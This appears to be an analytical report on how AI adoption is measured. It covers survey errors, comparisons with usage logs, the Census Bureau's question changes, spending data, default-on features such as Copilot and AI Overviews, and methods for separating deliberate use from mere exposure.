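Suppose 10% of AI users say they don't use it, and 10% of non-users say they do. When 10% of people use AI, the survey shows 18%, because the non-users who wrongly say yes outnumber the users who wrongly say no. When 90% use it, the survey shows 82%. The survey therefore overstates early adoption, understates late adoption, and shows an 80-point rise as only 64 points. Asking the same question every year doesn't fix this, even if the error rates stay constant.

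With embedded AI, the share of users who wrongly say no could be far higher. If 80% of people used an AI feature but half of them didn't recognise it, and 10% of non-users wrongly said yes, the survey would report 42%. A campaign that taught people to recognise the feature could nearly double the reported share with no change in use.

A survey can also attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Among 960 Americans surveyed for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 85% had used ChatGPT and 93% had used at least one generative AI tool. The researchers suspect that their recruitment notice, titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", drew people interested in the subject. They also recruited through Prolific, whose participants tend to know more about technology than most people. Weighting a sample by age, sex and education wouldn't fully correct for interest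 in AI, since an enthusiastic 60-year-old would still represent people of the same age who have never tried it.

### Checking answers against logs

Researchers have long compared what people say about their use of phones and websites with automatic records. The best-known synthesis, a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, found only a moderate correlation between the two and reported that people can either underestimate or overestimate their use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) summarises this and related work. Other researchers found that Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited it, so a single adjustment can't correct both answers. TikTok users also tended to overestimate their time on the app.

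In one of the most direct comparisons for AI, *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 5,111 product managers at Microsoft, who plan and coordinate software development. Of the 885 who replied, 731 let the researchers see their usage records. Among those who didn't manage other staff, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily.

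The researchers compared how often people said they used generative AI with how many requests they had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the two measures ranked people in the same order and 0 means no consistent relationship. People who reported more use tended to send more requests, but with many exceptions.

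The survey answers were probably more accurate than that correlation suggests. The survey asked about all generative AI tools, while the logs covered only one. Someone who used a coding assistant every day and Copilot once a month could truthfully report daily use and still appear to exaggerate. Most respondents also gave similar answers, which makes a high correlation harder to obtain.

Respondents also had reasons to exaggerate. About one manager in four mentioned pressure from leaders to increase the use of AI, and one respondent complained of "performative posturing". In any case, almost everyone in the survey used AI, so the comparison is little help in judging whether surveys can separate users from non-users, which a national adoption figure requires.

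People may also misjudge what they use AI for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people ask chatbots for judgements and decisions about their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. They analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who had donated their chat histories. Participants under-reported how often they asked the chatbot to judge or decide for them, and a report on their own prompts often surprised them. The sample is tiny, but the participants had every reason to know that researchers could check their answers.

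Logs can also provide information that no survey respondent could. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing records to identify the websites people visit in the minutes before and after they use ChatGPT, and compares this browsing with that of similar households that never use it.

People who share their logs may be unusual. In the study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 2,884 people on Prolific qualified as regular ChatGPT users, but only 767 finished and donated their histories. When researchers went back to those 767 for a second study, they received 425 histories, from about 15% of the people who had originally qualified.

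*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who donated their conversations with the chatbot service Character.AI with those who didn't. The donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots. Their logs may be accurate but still not represent typical users.

The most useful study for a forecaster would recruit a random sample of the population, including people who say they never use AI, and compare their answers with usage records from all their devices. It would also need to record AI output inside other products. Researchers could then estimate what share of users say they don't use AI and what share of non-users say they do, separately for chatbots and embedded AI, and put those rates into the formula above.

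### Choosing a source for a particular question

Until such a study exists, a forecaster can use the following procedure:

1. Write the question with a population, a period and an action in it, such as "What share of American adults sent a message to a chatbot in the past week?"
2. Choose the source that comes closest to recording that action.
3. Find a second source with different weaknesses. List how its population, period and products differ, and whether each difference should make its figure higher or lower.
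4. If those differences can't explain the gap, look for errors in both sources. Averaging the two figures would only hide the problem.
5. To measure growth, use one source throughout and check that its definition and method stayed the same.

| Question | Start with | Compare with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of a country's people use chatbots? | A survey of a random sample that names the chatbots | Microsoft's estimate | People misremember or exaggerate |
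| How many people use ChatGPT each week? | OpenAI's user total | A survey question about ChatGPT | One person may have several accounts |
| When did chatbot use speed up? | Microsoft's or the OECD's series | OpenAI's Signals | People move to phones, or the method changes |
| Which of two countries uses chatbots more? | Microsoft's estimates, if both countries have enough data | The OECD's measure | Blending and regional averages hide differences |
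| How many people see AI output in search? | Browsing records | Company totals | Records miss some devices |
| How many people know they are using embedded AI? | Survey answers and logs from the same people | A survey that describes the feature without calling it AI | People who share logs are unusual |
| What do people use chatbots for? | Chat logs | A survey about their purposes | A few heavy users dominate the messages |

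The procedure puts weekly chatbot use among American adults in late 2025 at roughly 28% to 39%. The low end is Microsoft's estimate, which is probably too low, and the high end comes from the answers about usual frequency. The poll's 35% for ChatGPT lies between them. The 57% is a better starting point for a forecast that includes AI inside other products, but it still excludes people who used that AI without recognising it.

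## Measuring use at work when AI comes inside bought software

People at work often use AI that someone else chose, and sometimes nobody at their firm chose it. For example, a supplier may add an AI assistant in a routine update to office or accounting software that the firm licensed years ago. The firm has then "adopted" AI without buying anything or changing a setting.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, all licensed for an office suite that has just added an AI assistant. The IT department leaves the assistant on for 800 of them. Over four weeks, 240 use it at least once, and 30 change how they do part of their job. The company's adoption rate is 100%, 80%, 24% or 3%, depending on what counts as adoption.

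| Count | Who usually has the data | What can raise it when nobody works differently |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that include AI | The supplier | The supplier adds AI to an existing plan |
| People with the feature switched on | The firm's IT department | The supplier changes a default |
| People who use it | The supplier and the IT department | The supplier makes the button more prominent |
| Tasks that people do differently | Often nobody | Staff exaggerate when a survey asks them |

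The same company would also look different in each of the main American data sources. The Census Bureau's survey would count it as an AI user if the person answering knew about the assistant. Ramp's index of business spending would leave it out, because the company has paid no AI supplier. A survey of its staff would count up to 24% of them as having used AI that month, plus anyone who used only ChatGPT.

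### The Census Bureau's change of question

The Census Bureau reworded its AI question in November 2025, which raised measured use from about 10% of firms to about 18%. The change matters especially for AI inside bought software. The bureau used to ask whether firms had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that wording set production apart from simple tasks such as drafting emails. The bureau now asks about a firm's use of AI "in any of its business functions".

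Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons for changing its question. In interviews, some respondents said the old question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others first answered no but turned out to be using AI in hiring or accounting, or through "AI tools provided as part of software workflows". The new question therefore covers AI inside bought software, as long as the respondent knows it is there.

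The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire defines AI broadly, as computer systems and software that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. It has no question about whether the AI came inside software that the firm had bought for another purpose. A firm that spent a year building its own system and a firm whose payroll program gained a chatbot would both answer yes when asked if they use AI.

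One survey question comes close to identifying firms that got AI by default. In a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau asked AI-using firms what they had changed to use AI, such as training staff or developing new workflows. Firms could answer that they had made no changes. Many that gave this answer were probably in this group, but a firm whose staff started using a free chatbot could have given it too.

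The Bureau had to start a new series because the wording changed. A forecaster who joined the old and new series would see use rise from about 10% in October 2025 to 24.6% a year later, and might conclude it had more than doubled. Within the new series, use rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, an increase of 42%.

The new wording affected some industries far more than others, so scaling up the old figures wouldn't fully repair the break. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that measured use jumped by 47% in professional services but 159% in manufacturing. A manufacturer that used AI only in marketing would have answered no to the old question, whereas almost anything a consultancy does with AI helps produce its service.

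#### The latest reading

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Bureau's data, puts AI use at 25.0% of firms in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. That reading follows another break in the series, when an executive order led the survey to change its wording. Since October 19 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. According to Willison, it also gives new examples, such as "SI-powered data analysis" and virtual SI agents for customer service.

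The second rewording seems to have mattered much less than the first. Between mid-June and early October, measured use grew about half a percentage point per survey. If that had continued, the next two readings would have been about 25.1% and 25.6%. The actual readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. Gaps this small could be due to chance, since the series had already fallen 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026.

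The rewording may have made more firms unsure of their answer. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% answered "do not know", up from 10% or 11% at the end of 2025 by Allen's account. It adds that nobody has established a link between the rise and the rewording. Some respondents may not know what is inside their software. If 25.0% of firms said yes and 13.9% didn't know, the true share of users could be between 25% and 39%, even if everyone else answered correctly.

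### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can describe the same months

Allen compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau's survey put AI use at 18% of firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used some kind of AI, and 54% were at firms that used language models.

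A small example shows how such different figures can all be correct. Nine firms have 10 workers each, and a tenth firm has 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its workers use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are at a firm that uses it.

In the United States, too, employment is concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms use AI more than small ones do. The executive survey weights firms by their number of employees, while the 18% figure counts every firm equally. Allen therefore expects differences in the samples and in what each survey counts to explain most of the gap.

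Weighting by employment alone closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the 18% and 78% figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applied this weighting to the Census Bureau's own data and got 32%.

The mix of industries may explain much of the rest. John Haltiwanger, who worked on the paper, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Census data show rates of 50% to 70% for larger firms in AI-intensive sectors, and that the results are very similar to those of the executive surveys when the mix of firm sizes and industries is similar. If so, the 78% describes large firms in industries such as finance and software better than it describes American employers as a whole.

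Executives may also answer differently from the people who fill in the Census survey. Executives probably know more about what their firm has bought, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Census respondents may still think the question refers to substantial use, even though its wording has changed.

| Late-2025 figure | What it is a share of | Source |
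|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that used AI in any business function | Census Bureau |
| 23% | Firms whose employees used AI for work tasks | Census Bureau supplement |
| 32% | Workers at firms that used AI in any business function | Census Bureau supplement, weighted by employment |
| 41% | Workers at firms whose employees used AI for work tasks | Census Bureau supplement, weighted by employment |
| 41% | Workers who used generative AI in their jobs | Real-Time Population Survey |
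| 46.6% | Businesses on Ramp that paid for an AI product | Ramp |
| 54% | Workers at firms that used language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
| 78% | Workers at firms that used AI of any kind | Survey of Business Uncertainty |

The Census supplement found that 41% of workers were at firms where at least some employees used AI, while the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used it themselves. These matching figures conflict, because both could be right only if practically everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did.

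One likely reason is that the person answering for a large firm doesn't know what all its staff are doing. Another is that people who answer online surveys may use AI more than other workers do. The two surveys also cover different workers, since the Census Bureau's leaves out farms and businesses with no employees.

The Census supplement may also be biased by nonresponse. Bonney and colleagues report about 117,000 responses, enough to make random error small, but a response rate of only around 10%. If firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to answer questions about it, a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias.

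Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of the labour force that uses it, and the executive survey as an upper limit on how many workers have access to it at work. That limit may still be too low where a supplier has switched on an AI feature that executives haven't heard of.

None of the three headline figures shows how much people use AI. In total, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs, and about six in seven of them had done so in the previous week. But only 12% of all workers had used it every day that week.

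### American and European firms

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms have tended to find the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this contradiction to differences in the survey questions.

The main European survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and software that generates text, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. The list may help respondents recognise AI in products they already have. The old American question covered only the use of AI in production. Among EU firms that use AI, 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

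On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI in production, compared with about 4% in the EU. If the European ratio held in the United States, about 34% of American firms would have been using AI for some purpose, one of the highest rates in the comparison.

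The Census Bureau's change of question provided a direct test of that projection. American firms reported a rate of 10% in October 2025, which the European ratio would raise to 45.4%. The rate reported under the new question was 17%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted increase.

The St. Louis Fed suggests, plausibly, that firms asked a general question with a few examples still overlook uses that a list of technologies would remind them of. When the Census supplement asked specifically about employees using AI for tasks such as writing emails, the share rose to 23%, still only about half the predicted figure. American firms may also use AI differently from European ones, in which case the ratio doesn't apply to them. The Census Bureau could test whether the question's wording explains the gap by showing the European list to a random half of its sample.

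Evidence from workers supports the idea that American firms aren't behind. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analyses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Across those countries, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, and national figures ranged from under 3% to about 25%. The American figure was 26% in late 2024. The European interviews took place several months earlier and weren't online, so the true difference may be smaller. All these figures are now well out of date.

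### Paid subscriptions

Ramp's AI index avoids the problems of question wording by tracking what businesses buy. According to Benaich, Ramp counts a business as an AI adopter if it made any payment for an AI product or service during the month. The index rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% by September 2026.

Unlike a feature that is on by default, a payment shows that someone at the firm wanted the product enough to buy it. But a firm with 500 employees counts as an adopter even if only one of them has a subscription. Ramp's customers also chose a modern spending platform, so they may be quicker than other businesses to buy new software.

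Because the index leaves out most bundled AI, its figures for individual suppliers can mislead. In December 2025 it showed 36.8% of businesses paying OpenAI and only 4.3% paying Google. Ramp warns that the index probably undercounts businesses that get Gemini at no extra cost with Google Workspace, a package of email and office software.

Bundling could even lower the index while use stays the same or rises. If a business pays separately for an AI assistant and the supplier then includes the assistant in the price of the main package, the separate payment disappears from the records. A forecaster who sees one supplier's share fall in spending data should first check whether that supplier has changed what its packages include.

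### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft has sold its office assistant in several ways, so the numbers of people who have it, use it and pay for it can differ widely. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft began selling it to large businesses in November 2023 for $30 per person per month on top of their existing subscriptions. In 2025 Microsoft added a more limited assistant, Copilot Chat, to the same programs at no extra charge, so an employee can use "Copilot" at work even if their employer has never paid extra for it.

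*Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reported in July 2026 that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers paid for Copilot, and that far fewer used it weekly. A forecast that counted every commercial customer as a paying Copilot user would be at least 22 times too high.

A low share of paying customers doesn't show that workers have little use for AI, since some will be content with the free assistant and others may prefer ChatGPT. A paid licence isn't good evidence that an employee wants Copilot either, because the employer chose to buy it and the employee may just have seen a new button appear in Word.

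Usage counts can also overstate adoption. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, the dashboard Microsoft provides to employers defines an active Copilot user as someone who has performed at least one intentional action in the past 28 days. This should exclude people who merely saw a summary, but it still includes default-induced use, since pressing a button only because it is there is an intentional action.

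Microsoft also publishes a stricter method for analysts, which counts someone as a habitual user if they used Copilot in at least nine of the last 12 weeks. A power user meets that test and averages at least 15 actions a week, or 60 in four weeks. An active user may take only one action in those four weeks. A buyer deciding whether to renew licences should ask for the number of habitual users.

#### The Australian case

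Microsoft bundled Copilot more forcefully into its household subscriptions. In Australia, it added the assistant to existing Personal and Family plans in late 2024 and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159.

The country's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft had kept a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but the regulator said subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel. In November, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

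The case shows that a default can distort even payment figures, usually the strictest test of demand. The subscribers who stayed on the new plans paid more for a package that included Copilot, but many may have wanted only Word and Excel. If each of the 2.7 million had paid an extra A$50, Microsoft would have collected A$135 million a year that an analyst could mistake for evidence of demand for AI.

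Microsoft's refund offer came closer to an active choice because the company told subscribers about both plans. The share who moved to Classic would be informative, but would probably understate how many people didn't want Copilot, since some would have ignored the email.

### GitHub's switch-on of October 2026

On October 22, 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, switched on features that customers had left unconfigured in its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Analysts using Copilot data from late 2026 should mark that date, since use may rise afterwards among customers who made no decision.

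The effect may look gradual even though the switch-on was sudden. Until November 18, a count of people active in the past 28 days still includes days before the change. In monthly figures, October has only ten days with the new default, so November is the first full month. An analyst could easily mistake two months of increases for growing interest.

Customers who had already set the features to "on" or "off" can serve as a comparison group, because the new default shouldn't have affected them. If use jumps only among customers who had left the settings alone, the default probably caused it. The comparison is imperfect because firms that configure AI features are probably more interested in them. Later data will show how many administrators switched the features off again and how many programmers still used them months later.

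The effect is unlikely to show up in the Census Bureau's survey. Few American firms write software, and many of those that pay for GitHub Copilot were presumably already counted as AI users. The Bureau had also started asking about "Super Intelligence" only three days earlier, so either change could explain a small jump in its series.

### Measuring changed work

*Adoption Telemetry* proposes that firms stop treating counts of active users as a measure of adoption. Such counts include both an employee who tries an assistant twice a week and one whose job it has transformed. The paper cites figures from ActivTrak, a company that monitors how employees use their computers. About 82% of AI users keep using it from one quarter to the next, but it becomes a consistent part of work for only about 2%.

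The paper's alternative sorts groups of employees into five stages: noticing a tool, trying it, learning to use it, transforming some of their work with it, and embedding it in their routine. Software would assign the stages by applying published thresholds to usage logs. A manager could then see whether a team never tried the tool or tried it and gave up, two problems that call for different remedies. The method reports only on groups, to avoid spying on individuals.

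So far the method has worked only on simulated employees, whose true stage the software's author had set in advance. This shows that a computer can work out the stages, but not that the stages match what happens in a real office. The paper acknowledges that its thresholds still need testing against real outcomes.

Logs also record use of the tool rather than the work itself. ActivTrak found that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In a 40-hour week, 1% is 24 minutes. That could be trivial, or enough to summarise a dozen long reports, a job that would once have taken two days. AI that works in the background of other software may add no recorded time at all.

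A more direct approach is to ask people about their tasks, as the Real-Time Population Survey began doing in August 2025 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, 2026). It measures generative AI use for each of the ten most important tasks in a worker's occupation. If an accountant went from using AI for one task to using it for five, the survey would show the change, whereas a yes-or-no question would get the same answer both times. The survey still depends on workers noticing the AI, and using AI for a task doesn't necessarily change how someone does it.

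Studies of whether AI changes people's work have found little change so far. Henseke tested whether European workers' tasks had changed more where AI use was higher, and found no clearly detectable effect. He also cites an experiment in which access to Microsoft 365 Copilot reduced the time people spent on email but didn't change the number or mix of their tasks. In a Danish study, about 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks, rising to 17% in workplaces where the employer actively promoted it. All this research covers early use, and the tools have improved a great deal since the European interviews in 2024.

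The Census supplement shows a similar pattern for the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist employees with tasks they already did. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. According to Haltiwanger, these tended to be the firms that had reorganised the most. This suggests that counting firms that have reorganised may be more useful for anticipating job losses than counting firms that use AI.

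To find out whether a newly bundled assistant has changed its work, a firm could switch it on for some randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest. It would record the same things for every team, such as how long they take to close the monthly accounts and how many errors they later correct. If the teams with the assistant used it every day but closed the accounts no faster and no more accurately than the others, the firm would have many active users but no sign yet that the assistant had improved that part of its work.

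## Separating deliberate use from exposure in an adoption series

Switching an assistant on for some teams before others can show whether it changes their work, but not how many people would have turned it on themselves. A published total for a default-on feature may include three groups: people who would turn the feature on if it were off, people who interact with it only because it is on, and people who were exposed to it without interacting with it.

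| Group | Data that identify it | What an outsider can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Would switch it on | A holdout group that starts with the feature off but can enable it | Use before the feature came on by default |
| Interact only because it is on | Logs of everyone who interacted, minus the group above | The rise in interactions when the company switched it on |
| Merely exposed | Logs of everyone who saw it, minus everyone who interacted | Browsing records |

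The last two groups are hard to separate when people use a feature by reading it, as with AI Overviews, because logs don't record whether someone read the text or scrolled past it.

A forecaster can correct a total in five steps:

1. Express the total as a share of everyone who has the product.
2. Find out which event the company counts. If using the feature requires an action, take out the people who only saw it.
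3. Estimate how many people would switch the feature on without having tried it.
4. Estimate how many would keep it if they had to choose after trying it.
5. If there are no data for step 3 or 4, set a lower and an upper limit and run the forecast with both.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An app has 1,000 users, and the company that makes it counts 600 of them as AI users. In a holdout group where the feature is off by default, 120 per 1,000 people switch it on. The company later makes its experienced users choose whether to keep the feature, and 210 of the 1,000 keep it.

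Demand is therefore 120 before trying the feature and 210 after. The difference of 90 is learning caused by exposure, and the other 390 of the 600 is not deliberate use. Suppose the logs also show that 150 of the 600 only saw the feature, and that everyone who kept it had interacted with it. The total then breaks down as:

600 = 120 (wanted it from the start) + 90 (came to want it) + 240 (interacted only because it was on) + 150 (merely exposed)

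The 90 is a net figure, so if 30 of the original 120 tried the feature and disliked it, 120 other people must have come to want it.

A forecaster may need either demand figure. The 120 is the better guide to how many people would use a similar feature they had to find themselves, such as a rival's new app. The 210 is the better guide to how many would keep using the feature if a regulator made the company ask existing users for permission. The gap can be much larger than in this example, as it was for Bing in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

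The calculation assumes that people in the holdout group know about the switch, but they have to find it, whereas the experienced users only have to answer a question. If another 50 per 1,000 in the holdout group would have said yes to the same question, only 40 of the 90 is due to learning. The company can check this by asking both groups the question on the same day. It should also allow for chance, because with 1,000 people in the holdout group, the 95% confidence interval around 120 runs from about 100 to 140.

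People in the holdout group must also be able to switch the feature on. In the early Microsoft 365 Copilot trial described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms agreed to hand out at least 50 licences at random. Comparing staff with and without licences can measure how Copilot affects their work, but not how many of those without a licence would have turned it on, because they had no way to do so.

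### When the company publishes only a total

If the app's maker published only the 600, the number of deliberate users could be anything from 0 to 600. An outsider can narrow that range with two other counts:

people who did something a default can't cause ≤ deliberate users ≤ people who interacted

A default usually can't cause people to pay extra for the feature, although the Australian Copilot case is an exception. It also usually can't cause them to switch the feature on while it is still optional. If 80 people did that before the company made it the default, and they still use it, the lower limit on the number of deliberate users is 80. If 450 people have interacted with it, the upper limit is 450.

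The range from 80 to 450 is wide, but it rules out a forecast that needs 500 willing users. There is no reason to prefer the midpoint of 265, which in this example is higher than both demand figures. The upper limit applies only to people who already use the feature, and others might want it but not have noticed the button.

### Methods for outsiders

Outsiders without a holdout group can look for jumps in adoption at rollout dates, compare countries that got a feature at different times, or measure how deeply people use it.

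| Method | Main assumption | Sign of failure | How it can overcorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout dates | Nothing else changed use at the same time | Use was already diverging from the comparison group | It treats people who were about to start anyway as default-induced users |
| Country comparisons | Use would otherwise have moved in parallel | The answer depends heavily on the comparison country | It treats people who had never heard of the feature as not wanting it |
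| Depth of use | People who want a feature use it often | Heavy users of the whole product dominate the count | It drops people who use the feature rarely but on purpose |

Rollout dates and country comparisons usually rely on the same calculation, known as difference-in-differences:

effect of the rollout = change where the feature arrived − change where it did not

Suppose the invented app's AI users rose from 80 to 600 when the company switched the feature on, while users of a similar optional feature in another app rose from 80 to 90. The rollout then added about 510 users, which is the rise of 520 minus the other app's rise of 10. That leaves 90 of the 600, fewer than the 120 in the holdout group, because some people who wanted the feature hadn't yet found the switch.

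### Rollout dates

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used a rollout date to study ChatGPT Search, which lets the chatbot look things up on the web. OpenAI opened the feature to people without accounts on February 5, 2025. The researchers compared two groups of American households: 945 that had been using ChatGPT without an account, and 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT.

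After the rollout, the ChatGPT households averaged 0.117 more sessions a week than the comparison implied, or about one extra session every eight or nine weeks. The increase was gradual, as one would expect if people discover a feature by using it. When a company counts everyone who sees a default-on feature, its total should rise much faster.

The average household's use of ordinary search engines did not detectably change. But households that had searched relatively little beforehand made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of about 36%. An average can therefore stay flat even when some people have switched from one product to another.

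The date is useful because OpenAI chose it. People who choose their own starting date may do so because something else in their lives has changed. In the same data, households that began using ChatGPT regularly ran ordinary searches more often for the first four weeks, but about 39% less often than before by weeks 20 to 30. Some may have started because they were looking for a job, which would have changed how much they searched anyway.

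Shi and colleagues also report a comparison that failed a check. Ordinary searches fell sooner among households that adopted ChatGPT after February 5 than among earlier adopters, possibly because ChatGPT Search was replacing those searches. But the gap between the two groups was already changing in the weeks before they adopted (p = 0.023). The researchers also chose their statistical method after comparing alternatives, and they call the result exploratory.

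A rollout can also lack a single clear date. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit communities that appear in AI Overviews with adult communities, which Google leaves out. After August 15, 2024, when Google expanded Overviews internationally, average daily comments rose from 105 to 115 in the first group and fell from 32 to 29 in the second. But Americans had had Overviews since May, so the "before" averages include three months in which many readers already saw them. If Overviews encourage people to comment, the comparison understates their effect.

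Exposure can also keep rising long after a launch. *The Rise of AI Search* used its own sample of searches and found that exposure to AI Overviews rose by an average of 67% between 2024 and 2025 in the seven countries that already had them. The paper warns that most other studies can't separate changes in what Google shows from changes in what people search for. Survey series can also jump for unrelated reasons, as the Census Bureau's did when the bureau reworded its question.

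### Countries that got a feature later

Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 but only began adding them in the EU in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to estimate how many visitors Wikipedia lost. It compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions.

Average monthly visits from search engines to an English article fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it, a drop of 15.7%. Someone looking only at those numbers might blame Overviews for all of it. But visits to the German articles fell too, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. Relative to German, English visits fell by 5.45%:

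(3,559 ÷ 4,222) ÷ (557 ÷ 624) ≈ 0.945

About two thirds of the drop had nothing to do with Overviews, provided that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel.

The researchers tested that assumption in several ways. They pretended that the launch had happened in March 2024 and found no significant drop at that date. They also calculated that the result holds if, in each month after the launch, the two languages drifted apart for other reasons by no more than 40% of the largest monthly drift before it. They consider this reassuring because such drifts could add up over eight months. But one or two months of normal divergence might be enough to explain a drop this small.

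The estimated drop also depends on the comparison language. English visits fell by 4.82% relative to French, but by 16.53% relative to Japanese. The Japanese comparison had to end in July 2024, before Overviews reached Japan, and visits to Japanese articles rose slightly over that shorter period. English visits fell relative to all three languages, but a forecaster would need a much wider range than the German and French figures alone would give.

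Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the effect of making Overviews available, not the effect of seeing one. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Dividing 5.45% by 0.4 would put the drop among Americans at about 14%, but that estimate would be too high if English readers elsewhere were also getting Overviews by late 2024.

The distinction between use and exposure also arises when a researcher knows exactly who has access. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, customer service staff who had an AI assistant used it in 21.5% of their chats. As a hypothetical example, if access shortened all chats by an average of 2%, and the assistant had no effect on chats where staff ignored it, it would have shortened the chats where they used it by about 9%. The experiment estimates the effects of access and use separately.

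#### Use without new demand

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a button that drafts a petition with AI. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got it eleven weeks before Australians did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the 26 weeks before the full launch because Change.org was then testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Otherwise the "before" period would have included some people who already had the tool.

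They estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions people wrote with access to the tool. The median petition became 49% longer, but the number of people taking part didn't change, and petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures. Many people clearly found the button convenient, but a forecaster would have been wrong to predict from its heavy use that more people would start petitions.

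#### Apple Intelligence, Siri AI and Meta AI in Europe

Apple brought Apple Intelligence to iPhones and iPads in the EU at the end of March 2025, in an update that also added French, German, Italian and Spanish (Apple, 2025). Most people in Germany gained access and a version in their own language on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Ireland would be a better test because the English version already existed and most people there lacked only access to it.

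A general survey of AI use in Europe would have trouble isolating the effect of Apple's launch, because Google began introducing AI Overviews in the EU in early 2025 and Meta AI reached much of Europe between October 2024 and May 2025. A jump in spring 2025 in the share of Europeans who say they use AI could come from any of the three. The survey would need questions about each product by name to tell them apart.

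The Reuters Institute's survey can help show how much such responses overstate exposure. In France, 29% of respondents reported seeing an AI search answer, although Google offered none there. The average for the other five countries was about 59%. If people there were as likely to be mistaken or to use another AI search engine, Google's Overviews would explain only about 30 of those 59 percentage points.

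A newer delay allows a comparison between devices as well as countries. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the company's new assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU that year, but would be available there on Macs. In October, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) reported that the assistant was still missing from iPhones there, with no release date.

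A researcher could first check whether Mac owners in Germany and the United States are equally interested in Siri AI. If they are, the share of German iPhone owners who install another assistant would give some idea of what American iPhone owners would do without Siri AI. Some German iPhone owners may use Siri AI on their Macs instead, so the researcher should look separately at those who have no Mac.

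The comparison works best if Apple's reasons for the delay have nothing to do with how much Europeans want the product. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, while the European Commission says the decision was Apple's alone (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Neither side cites a lack of interest among Europeans. But the public dispute may have made some Europeans more curious about Siri AI, or more wary of it.

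### Depth of use

Depth measures include how many days a week someone uses a feature, whether they come back to it, and how long they spend on it. They are good at filtering out accidental use. Shi and colleagues count a household as having adopted ChatGPT only if it used the chatbot in at least three consecutive weeks. Suppose people open Meta AI by mistake on 1.1% of days, as in the earlier calculation. More than a quarter would open it by mistake at least once in 30 days, but only about one in 2,400 would in each of three given weeks.

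Depth measures are much worse at filtering out habits that defaults create. Someone who searches WhatsApp for old messages every day could tap Meta AI's suggested questions every week without ever having wanted an AI assistant.

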